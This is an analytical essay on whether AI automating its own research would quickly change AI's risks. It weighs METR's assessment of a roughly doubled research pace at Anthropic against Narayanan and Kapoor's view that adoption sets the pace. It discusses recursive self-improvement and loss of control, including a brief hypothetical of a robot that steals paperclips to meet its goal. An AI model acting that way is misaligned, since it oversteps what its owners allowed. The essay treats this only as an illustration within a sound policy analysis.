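# Would faster AI research quickly change the risks AI poses? The normal-technology view and its critics

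## The question and how far AI research has been automated

Automated AI research means AI systems designing, running and interpreting the experiments that improve AI. The companies that build the most capable models already use them for a good deal of this work. This automation bears on an older dispute about whether states can govern AI by treaty at all. The pacing objection is that states make international rules too slowly to keep up with AI. For example, diplomats spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. The objection has some merit even if AI research continues at its present speed.

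Automation strengthens the pacing objection, because if AI speeds up AI research, more technical change will happen between a treaty's drafting and its entry into force, and whatever the treaty specifies may be out of date before it binds anyone. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, wrote in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) that some economic models predict automation could compress many years of progress, at the current rate, into months. In the extreme case, AI would improve AI in a loop, with each improvement speeding up the next. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and the very rapid rise in capability it would produce is called an intelligence explosion. The pacing objection depends on neither. If the pace of research only doubled, the four years that the Chemical Weapons Convention took to go from signature to entry into force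 would contain eight years of change at the old rate.

Faster AI research could make a governance target outdated, or it could change AI's risk profile. A governance target is the feature of AI that a rule is tied to, such as computing power, a capability or a use. The European Union's AI Act uses computing power when it presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rulebook of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a capability. It has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress. The AI Act also applies to a use when it forbids employers to infer their workers' emotions with AI, except for medical or safety purposes. The risk profile is which harms AI can cause at a given time, how likely and severe they are, and through whom they come. Either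 change can happen without the other. If developers learn to reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing power, a compute threshold will miss models its drafters meant to catch, even though no model can do anything new. A model may also acquire a dangerous new skill without making the ban on inferring workers' emotions any less apt.

### From invention to diffusion

People on both sides of this debate divide the path from a laboratory discovery to its effects on the world into four steps: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. AI coding agents have gone some way through all four. The invention was a method in which a language model runs the code it writes, reads the errors and tries again. Earlier systems only suggested text for a programmer to paste. The innovation was a product built on the method, such as Claude Code, which Anthropic launched as a research preview in February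 2025. Adoption is one user's or one firm's decision to use the product, and Anthropic's own engineers adopted it early and used it heavily. Diffusion is the spread of use through society, together with the changes in organisations and law that this requires. For coding agents, that includes settling who reviews the code they write, whom firms still hire as junior programmers, and who is liable when an agent's patch takes down a hospital's records. In *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 account of AI's part in its own research, Anthropic wrote that the diffusion of current models into the wider economy was still at an early stage.

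Deployment, which means making a system available, differs from any of this; a firm can deploy a model to everyone and few people may use it. Developers can also use a model themselves before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and this is called internal deployment. Internal deployment is enough for automated research, because the developer is its own first adopter and a new model can start work on its successor the day staff get access. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, and others who hold that AI is a "normal" technology whose effects arrive at the pace of adoption, are talking about the rest of the economy.

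### What the developers report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that as of May Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Work that Claude "leads" is still supervised by humans, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the June figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that they came out days after the company filed to go public.

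OpenAI made a comparable claim in September 2026. Its post *Research acceleration* announced that, by its own measurements, the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and continue to set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that month that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards it.

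Some of Anthropic's tests show the models' strengths more clearly than the code counts do. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another trial, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also did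 not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and showed Claude the session up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether Claude's next step or the researcher's was better. It rated Opus 4.5's step better 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen badly, the results are only weak evidence about whether Claude has better judgement than a researcher on an ordinary day. They are better evidence that Claude is improving. Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals.

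None of this measures how much faster the models are improving, which the pacing objection depends on. Anthropic concedes that eight times the code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa, writing for himself, asks what the eightfold figure implies about researchers' total output. If their work other than coding were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could not greatly increase the amount of code. A reader of his post adds that the limit would be a doubling if that other work were half the job. So either the other work is a looser constraint than that, or much of the extra code was unnecessary.

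Surveys are even weaker evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees in its research teams, and the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a literal fourfold gain is very unlikely, because it would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping AI and having technical staff who worked without it but did four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings. In May 2026 METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey of model use, citing the sample size, the framing of the questions and METR's own experience that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated.

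### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an outside assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to the account quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute metrics, headcount, internal surveys, spending on AI agents and internal documents on autonomous research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that they neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

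Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main figure behind this estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. Scores on Anthropic's version have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

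That interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but its other figures agree with the better-known accounts. The gap may exist because the index underrates Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. On the other hand, METR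 may be underestimating the pace if automating more research tasks is already speeding up progress again.

Anthropic had been adding training compute all along, so compute could explain the faster progress only if its growth had also sped up. METR had the company's training-compute figures for many areas of its work and said it was confident that faster compute growth had not caused the acceleration. Readers have to take this largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his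 statement in full.

Leaving aside training compute, METR offered what it called a guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Non-AI causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor (Brinsa reports both remarks). In informal Slack polls in October, employees rated themselves about twelve times as productive with the best internal model, which METR treated as very loose evidence. METR heard that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting people, with a few signs that fully autonomous contributions will matter more soon.

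### Is it a doubling, and is it AI's doing?

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. It said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and it lowered its confidence in that judgement because its most concrete evaluations had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). METR, which also read the private version, calculated from figures there that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It complained that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the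 company's early-warning threshold.

In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document that accompanies the model), Anthropic found no sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI. Mowshowitz gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The figure in the Claude Haiku 5.5 card was 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from much the same exercise, and is higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Two months of work inside the company changed the estimate only slightly, but METR now vouches for it.

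Anthropic's own rules set a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets it if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the doubling is plausibly attributable to AI rather than to compute or other inputs. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

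The answer depends on how strictly one reads the second condition. METR's central estimates are that the pace of progress is 1.9 times the old one and that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. If these figures are right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times, which is a large effect but less than the doubling attributable to AI that a strict reading requires. On a looser reading, it is enough that overall progress has roughly doubled and that AI is the main cause, and METR's figures meet both tests. Anthropic and METR are much closer together than the headlines about them suggest, and the data are not precise enough to distinguish 1.7 from 2.

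A more serious challenge to the 80 per cent concerns a kind of compute that METR's finding did not exclude. Training compute goes into the final model. Research compute runs the experiments by which staff find out which ideas are worth putting into it, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become more productive has every reason to buy more of it. He uses a model due to Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

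(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If research compute stayed fixed, labour would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 to double the pace of research. If both inputs doubled, the pace would double too, but labour would supply only 55 per cent of the gain in logarithmic terms, and some of the added labour is new staff rather than AI. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. He adds that this result does not depend on the particular equation used.

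The argument is good but less conclusive than it seems. If Anthropic bought the extra research compute because AI had enabled its researchers to use it, then AI indirectly caused the gains from that compute, and how to divide the credit between AI and compute is partly a matter of convention. The distinction matters more for what could slow the process down. If acceleration requires ever more machines for experiments, a limit on machines can restrain it, which is why Tadepalli thinks his result favours rules on research compute.

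### Reasons to doubt that it will continue

Agents do much worse without a scoring rubric. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A repeat on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are few, and both developers have since released stronger models, but the experiment tests the part of the job that a benchmark leaves out, and its outcome fits what Anthropic concedes about the choice of goals. It is not evidence against AI assistance doubling the speed of research, because a researcher can work twice as fast with help from an agent that could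 never write the paper alone.

The writer Ramez Naam argued against an imminent intelligence explosion more generally in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, published the essay and summarized its case: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of research; each gain in capability should bring a smaller speed-up than the last; faster progress will need exponentially more compute and money; and there was no sign yet that progress had accelerated. METR's report has weakened the last point. Mowshowitz grants that one can still argue from public models alone that the rate of progress has not changed, apart from a single step up at Mythos, but the unreleased models make this hard to maintain. Naam could not have seen those models in September. His other points concern what happens next, and a year of doubled pace at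 one company does not answer them.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated the cost of the second and third of these in November 2026. They accept that progress has accelerated but find, in Noahpinion's summary, that each unit of progress costs more in research spending than the one before. They infer from an economic model of recursive self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a new model doubles a company's effective research force. If the next improvement of the same size takes one and a half times as much research as the last, it arrives in three quarters of the time, and the loop speeds up. If it takes three times as much, it arrives in one and a half times the time, and the loop slows down even though AI is doing more of the work than ever. Nobody has measured well how much more research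 each improvement takes. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the coming twelve months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has limited confidence in its present view.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses progress in mathematics to argue that the loop of AI improving AI will speed up. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he says that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but that by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Models improved at mathematics because a machine can check their answers, which gives them endless practice. Patel thinks AI research is similar because one can check whether an idea improves the model. In his view, most of the work is persistence and borrowing ideas from neighbouring fields. Once AI matches the best human researchers, each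 automated researcher would do about fifty times as much work in a week as a person, since it would work about ten times faster and around the clock.

Patel and the sceptics disagree mostly about how much of AI research a machine can grade. A machine can grade attempts to make training code run faster, and the models' speedups on that task rose from 3 times to 52 times in under a year. Machines can't grade whether a finding is worth a paper, at least not yet, and two sets of authors rejected the agents' work on that kind of task. Anthropic leans towards Patel's view. It argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that the field has needed only a few large ideas, years apart. That may well be right about the past decade. But experiments take computers and time however quickly an agent can think of them, so researchers who worked fifty times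 as fast would not speed up progress by the same factor. With research compute held fixed, Greenblatt's exponents imply a speedup of somewhat under nine times.

The evidence supports the claim that AI research at one company has become roughly twice as fast on tasks with checkable answers. AI is probably the main cause, though its share is disputed. A speedup of several times is still a forecast, but people with access to the data take it seriously, and a treaty drafted now would have to work in the years the forecast covers. In his statement on METR's findings, McCandlish takes it as given that the pace of AI progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this assumption. It combines the question of how long a risk lags behind the capability that makes it possible with the question of how fast risks change once they begin to arrive.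 Risks could arrive after a long lag and then change rapidly. The next question is how soon the risks would change if AI research did become several times faster.

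## The normal-technology view that adoption sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if AI research sped up, AI's effects on society would still take decades to arrive. They made the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, and restated it that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies and expect AI to be transformative in the same way, though the word "normal" has misled some readers. They reject the view that AI is like a separate species, so capable and independent that the history of earlier technologies is no guide to it.

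The essay sets out a worldview and does not try to answer every objection. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities. The essay is also partly advice, since they think people can and should keep AI under control as a tool. Their list of things that will slow AI down therefore includes some that a society could choose to remove, such as safety regulation.

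They do not expect progress in AI to stall. In the guide, they were puzzled by readers who became more sympathetic to the thesis after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025. They replied that neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would be evidence about the thesis, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. The doubled pace of research at Anthropic therefore does not refute them, since whether they are right depends on what happens after the research.

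### A speed limit at each stage

In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure and its own obstacles.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The last mile; capability without reliability |
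| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes in organisations, laws and norms |

Automated research acts on methods, where Narayanan and Kapoor see herding as the main obstacle. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has dominated for most of the last ten years despite well-known limitations. The number of papers on AI was doubling in under two years when they wrote, but more papers need not mean more new ideas. The essay cites Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. Narayanan and Kapoor leave open whether automated researchers would herd less than human ones. They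 might, if experiments become easier to run and people can test unfashionable ideas that nobody had time for before, as one Anthropic researcher told METR was happening. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies even if progress in methods "can be arbitrarily sped up".

A new method then has to become a product. A model that can do a task most of the time is often useless as a product, a problem Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability-reliability gap. In an earlier post on AI agents, they gave the example of a system that has to call a language model dozens of times to book a flight. If each call fails 2 per cent of the time and a booking takes fifty calls, all of them succeed in only about 36 per cent of cases. Benchmarks hide this problem, and they also tend to test the wrong thing. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but lawyers do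 not spend their days answering exam questions. Products also need a great deal of ordinary engineering around the model. Social media recommendation systems, for example, rely on machine learning but still need something like a million lines of conventional code.

That last obstacle looks smaller than it did in April 2025. Coding agents now write conventional code in bulk, and a company whose agents produce most of its code should be able to build products faster too. Agents help less with reliability, because someone has to find out how a product fails when real people use it.

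Once a product exists, people have to learn to use it and change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor insist that deployment is not diffusion. They note in the guide that almost a year after OpenAI put its "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. Safety further delays adoption in high-stakes work. The two had earlier collected about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

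"AI as Normal Technology" also shows what can go wrong when an institution moves faster. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. The model's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. Errors like this are hard to catch in complex models, so hospitals and regulators have good reason to wait for evidence from use.

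Organisations and laws change slowest of all. Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical case is the electrification of factories, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned the whole building around the production line. They also had to give workers more autonomy and hire and train them differently. They could learn how to do this only by trying it in one industry after another. The guide's present-day example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the problems the delay causes. Better technology exists, but replacing the old system requires many parties to agree and a slow-moving institution to reform itself.

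AI may also speed up parts of a job that were not slowing it down. Earlier software has already made the easy gains in most offices, and Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly find that the remaining work is slow because of regulation or another outside constraint. In competitive fields such as legal services, each side can use the gains to do more work to keep up with the other, leaving neither better off.

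### Why innovation might have to wait for adoption

The essay also makes the stronger claim that the early stages depend on the later ones. Language models learned from text that people had already written. According to Narayanan's slides, that phase is over and AI now has to "learn by doing". Much of what an organisation knows is not written down. Firms and patients may refuse to share the data that does exist, and the law may forbid them to. To get a model that handles insurance claims well, a developer would have to put an imperfect one to work on claims and learn from the results, then do much the same in the next industry.

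Narayanan and Kapoor's best illustration compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through repeated rounds of practice, each producing data used to improve the system. AlphaZero needed only hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because safety limited how much developers could expand the driving in each round. A similar limit would apply to gaining new knowledge. Finding out whether a drug or an economic policy works requires trying it on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies will not and should not let AI systems run such experiments at great speed.

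Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, which Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, draws out the essay's assumptions. Newman concludes that on their view each round of progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the last one. He also raises the obvious objection that some skills, such as writing code, can be developed in the laboratory, and that a system that became extremely good at them might pick up other skills with little outside feedback.

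The first half of that reply now has good evidence behind it. Claude's rapid improvement at speeding up training code is easy to explain without customer feedback, because a machine can grade the attempts. Where AI research needs feedback from users, the developer's own staff can supply it within days. So the part of AI research that a machine can grade is more like chess than like driving. The second half, that such skills transfer, is less certain. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that even with a better way to train models, a hospital will still have to find out what works there. Their loop is plausible for medicine, driving and much of management. It is least plausible for AI research itself, and the pacing objection depends on it failing there.

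### From economics to risk

Narayanan and Kapoor extend this economic argument to risk. Their premise is that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. A long chain of causes runs from a new capability to its effects on society, and individuals, firms and governments can intervene at many points along it. They therefore need to worry less about how fast capabilities improve. The guide applies this reasoning to AI that improves itself, arguing that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

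Suppose, for example, that a model rewrites itself overnight and then proposes a far better cancer drug than any it could have found the day before. Patients in a trial would still have to take the drug for months before anyone knew whether it worked, a regulator would have to examine the results, and hospitals would have to decide to buy it. Further changes to the model's code would not make the trial any shorter.

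This view rests on a distinction between capability and power. The essay defines power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans hardly differ in biology from their distant ancestors, but only modern humans have the knowledge and tools to alter the planet's climate. Similarly, a more capable AI system becomes more powerful only if it gains access to money, machines or networks, or the authority to make decisions.

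Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. The fear is that capability will lead to power, and power to loss of control. They want to prevent capable systems from gaining power by limiting what those systems can reach. People who fear superintelligence, they say, are pessimistic about doing this, so they concentrate on aligning arbitrarily powerful systems with human goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the way organisations adopt technology to help, because a firm will see how a system handles small decisions before trusting it with large ones. For example, if a robot is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and steals them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

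In May 2025 they applied the distinction to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which one common definition describes as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They argued that building AGI would not be a milestone like the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb, which undeniably worked and quickly affected the war and the world order. A company's claim to have built AGI would be open to doubt, and the effects would not come quickly. Definitions of AGI refer to what a system can do, but its effects, which are what people care about, depend largely on the setting in which it is used. They concluded that there is no capability threshold beyond which humans can no longer stay in control, and that an announcement of AGI would give policymakers nothing to act on. They are right that the label alone should not trigger any action. Their argument does not settle whether a narrower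 threshold should, such as a measured doubling in the pace of research.

This explains why they give recursive self-improvement so little space. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, was surprised that they barely discussed it. He thinks the whole disagreement depends on it. They replied in the guide that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot overcome the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful systems. They also thought the field was nowhere close to achieving it, but their argument did not depend on that.

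The step from economics to risk is the weakest part of the argument, because "deployment" could mean either a model's release or its diffusion through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that developers now make new capabilities available to everyone at once, while diffusion takes decades. If risks arise at release, some can appear that same day, or earlier if the developer uses the model internally, and slow diffusion would not delay them. Slow diffusion would delay risks that arise only as AI diffuses, but this has to be shown for each kind of risk.

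Job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality and the erosion of a free press come from many people and organisations using AI, so they can hardly arrive before AI is widely used. The essay ranks these risks above the catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that slow adoption delays the risk. They wrote in May 2026 that an attacker need not go through slow organisational adoption, and they rely on defence and resilience instead. For loss of control, they argue that people can control AI without first aligning it. They say in the guide that their economic and safety arguments mostly do not overlap and that a reader can accept one without the other. So their view of catastrophic risk depends less on the pace of adoption than the summary of their thesis suggests.

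### Delay and rate

The economic argument has a simple arithmetical core. All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose an advance takes 4 years of research, 2 years to become a product and 10 years for society to adopt. Its effects arrive after

4 + 2 + 10 = 16 years.

If research becomes four times faster, the first term falls to 1 year and the total to 13, a saving of 19 per cent. Even if research took no time at all, the total would still be 12 years. Narayanan and Kapoor can be relaxed about the speed of research because speeding it up barely changes the date when most of the time goes on other things.

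But this is the date for a single advance, and research produces a series of them. Suppose that under the old pace a new capability arrives every 4 years, and each has its effects 12 years later. The effects come in years 16, 20, 24 and 28. If research is four times faster, capabilities arrive every year and their effects come in years 13, 14, 15 and 16. The first effect is only three years early, but after that society goes through twelve years' worth of change in three.

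A fixed delay between capability and its effects postpones the effects without slowing their growth. If C(t) is the level of capability at time t and its effects follow L years later, the effects at time t are C(t − L), and they grow exactly as fast as capability was growing L years before.

Two things could flatten the curve. Society might be able to absorb only so much at once, which would delay the adoption of later advances. Or the loop described above might hold, so that work on the next advance cannot begin until society has adopted the last one. The table gives the year each effect arrives under these assumptions.

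| Assumption | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace, fixed delay | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| Research four times faster, fixed delay | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Research four times faster, society absorbs one advance every 4 years | 13 | 17 | 21 | 25 |
| Old pace, each advance waits for adoption of the last | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
| Research four times faster, each advance waits for adoption of the last | 13 | 26 | 39 | 52 |

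Narayanan and Kapoor need one of the last two mechanisms to support their broader claim that the speed of progress in methods is "not directly relevant" to AI's impacts. A fixed delay is enough to support the claim that the first large effects are a long way off, but not the broader one, because in the second row the effects arrive four times as often. Under the loop, faster research raises the rate of change by only about 23 per cent, because it shortens the cycle from sixteen years to thirteen.

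The essay claims that diffusion can go no faster than individuals, organisations and institutions can adapt. The history it cites mostly supports a weaker claim, that society took about forty years to get the benefit of one technology, electricity. It doesn't show how fast a factory that had finally reorganised could take in the next few improvements, which might have been quite fast.

Another difficulty with the limit on absorption is that late adopters can skip models. A hospital that can reorganise itself only once every four years can go straight to the newest model without installing those released in between. It then makes no more changes than before, but each one is bigger. Society's limited capacity to absorb change therefore slows the change itself only if something also limits the size of each step. Safety rules that demand fresh evidence for each new system could do this, as could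 the time people need to learn unfamiliar work. Neither is guaranteed, and lawmakers can repeal the safety rules.

The loop is therefore the best remaining support for their position, but it holds only in some fields. Where progress depends on practice in the world, faster AI research will probably speed up change only modestly. Where a laboratory can produce the whole advance, the second row of the table is the better guide, and the effects will start late but then follow in quick succession.

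AI might also shorten the later stages. If coding agents cut product development from 2 years to 1 and adoption falls from 10 years to 5, the total with faster research is 7 years, a cut of 56 per cent. Newman suggests that adoption might speed up because a sufficiently capable AI system could adapt itself to the job as it stands, whereas firms had to rearrange their factories around electricity. AI might also be so useful that firms push through the barriers, or new companies that ignore the rules might drive out the cautious ones, as Uber did with taxi firms. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They would answer Newman's other points by citing obstacles like those in air traffic control, where the delay has little to do with how good the technology is.

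A delay that shrinks over time can also make effects arrive closer together than the capabilities that caused them. Suppose one capability arrives in year 1 and takes twelve years to have its effects, while another arrives in year 5 and takes eight. Both sets of effects arrive in year 13, so society has to cope with them together even though the capabilities came four years apart. With a constant delay, the effects would also have come four years apart.

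A long delay would still help treaty negotiators. Twelve years' notice of a harm would have been about enough to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention. But negotiators would need to use that time to prepare for changes that come in quicker succession, because a rule that suited the first change might be out of date by the time the fourth arrived.

### Why so little has changed so far

The economist Noah Smith took up the same puzzle in July 2026. AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematics problem that had been open for 87 years, and he thought it was becoming clear that people had built machines smarter than themselves. Yet most people still lived much as before. Employment had not been significantly disrupted, and productivity growth was decent but not remarkable.

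One explanation, from the writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith quotes, is that bottlenecks such as governance are to blame, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Smith was more interested in a rival explanation, that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, compares making a system more intelligent to making a ball rounder. A ball can only get so round, and near that limit further polishing does very little. Smith adds that even a perfect reasoner can extract only as much information as the data contain, and that in chaotic systems a tiny measurement error ruins any forecast.

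Narayanan and Kapoor hold a version of this view too. They argue that for some tasks, such as forecasting elections, chance makes some error unavoidable, and trained people using simple tools are already close to that minimum. Smith thinks AI would still be important despite diminishing returns, because even if machines never become much cleverer than the cleverest people, their owners can copy them. A country can build more data centres to run more agents, whereas it cannot quickly increase its supply of human minds.

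The two explanations have very different implications for faster research. If friction is holding back the effects of AI, unrealised change is building up, and automated research will add to it faster. Much of that change could then happen at once if the friction eases. If intelligence has instead run into diminishing returns, no such change is building up, and faster research will mostly bring small improvements to abilities that are already near their useful limit. Each explanation can be true of different kinds of work. Mathematics evidently had plenty of room left for improvement, while choosing a good restaurant may have very little.

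We cannot tell from the present calm which view is right, or whether society can absorb only so much change at a time or merely absorbs it after a delay. If the delay were twelve years, the economy of 2026 would be feeling the effects of the AI of 2014, and it would look just as calm whether or not rapid change was coming. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this calm, and it is evidence against people who expected upheaval as soon as machines became this capable. But it is only weak evidence that faster research will not produce faster change later.

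### The authors' own qualifications

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Elsewhere in the guide, they add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale and not just in the details. They also decline to say what comes after the world of advanced AI that they describe. They say that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial society but could not have predicted computers.

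Narayanan went further in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. He argued that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. He said that people should take self-improvement seriously, though he was not very worried about it. In his view, no milestone a company might reach in its laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

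The footnote, at least, is consistent with the guide's claim that the thesis holds even if AI improves itself, because someone can be less confident of a conclusion under some condition and still hold it. For example, an engineer can believe that a bridge will survive a flood and also that it is more likely to fall in a flood than on a dry day.

The keynote is harder to reconcile with the guide. The guide argues that self-improvement should not break the framework at all, because the limits are external and no redesign of the system can remove them. If that argument were as strong as the guide suggests, Narayanan's exception for a discontinuity would be unnecessary. Self-improvement is only one possible source of a discontinuity, and the framework would survive if AI improved itself gradually. But if self-improvement could produce a discontinuity that defeats the framework, then whether it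 will do so is a crux after all. The more cautious position of 2026 is easier to defend, but it drops the claim that made the thesis so reassuring about automated research.

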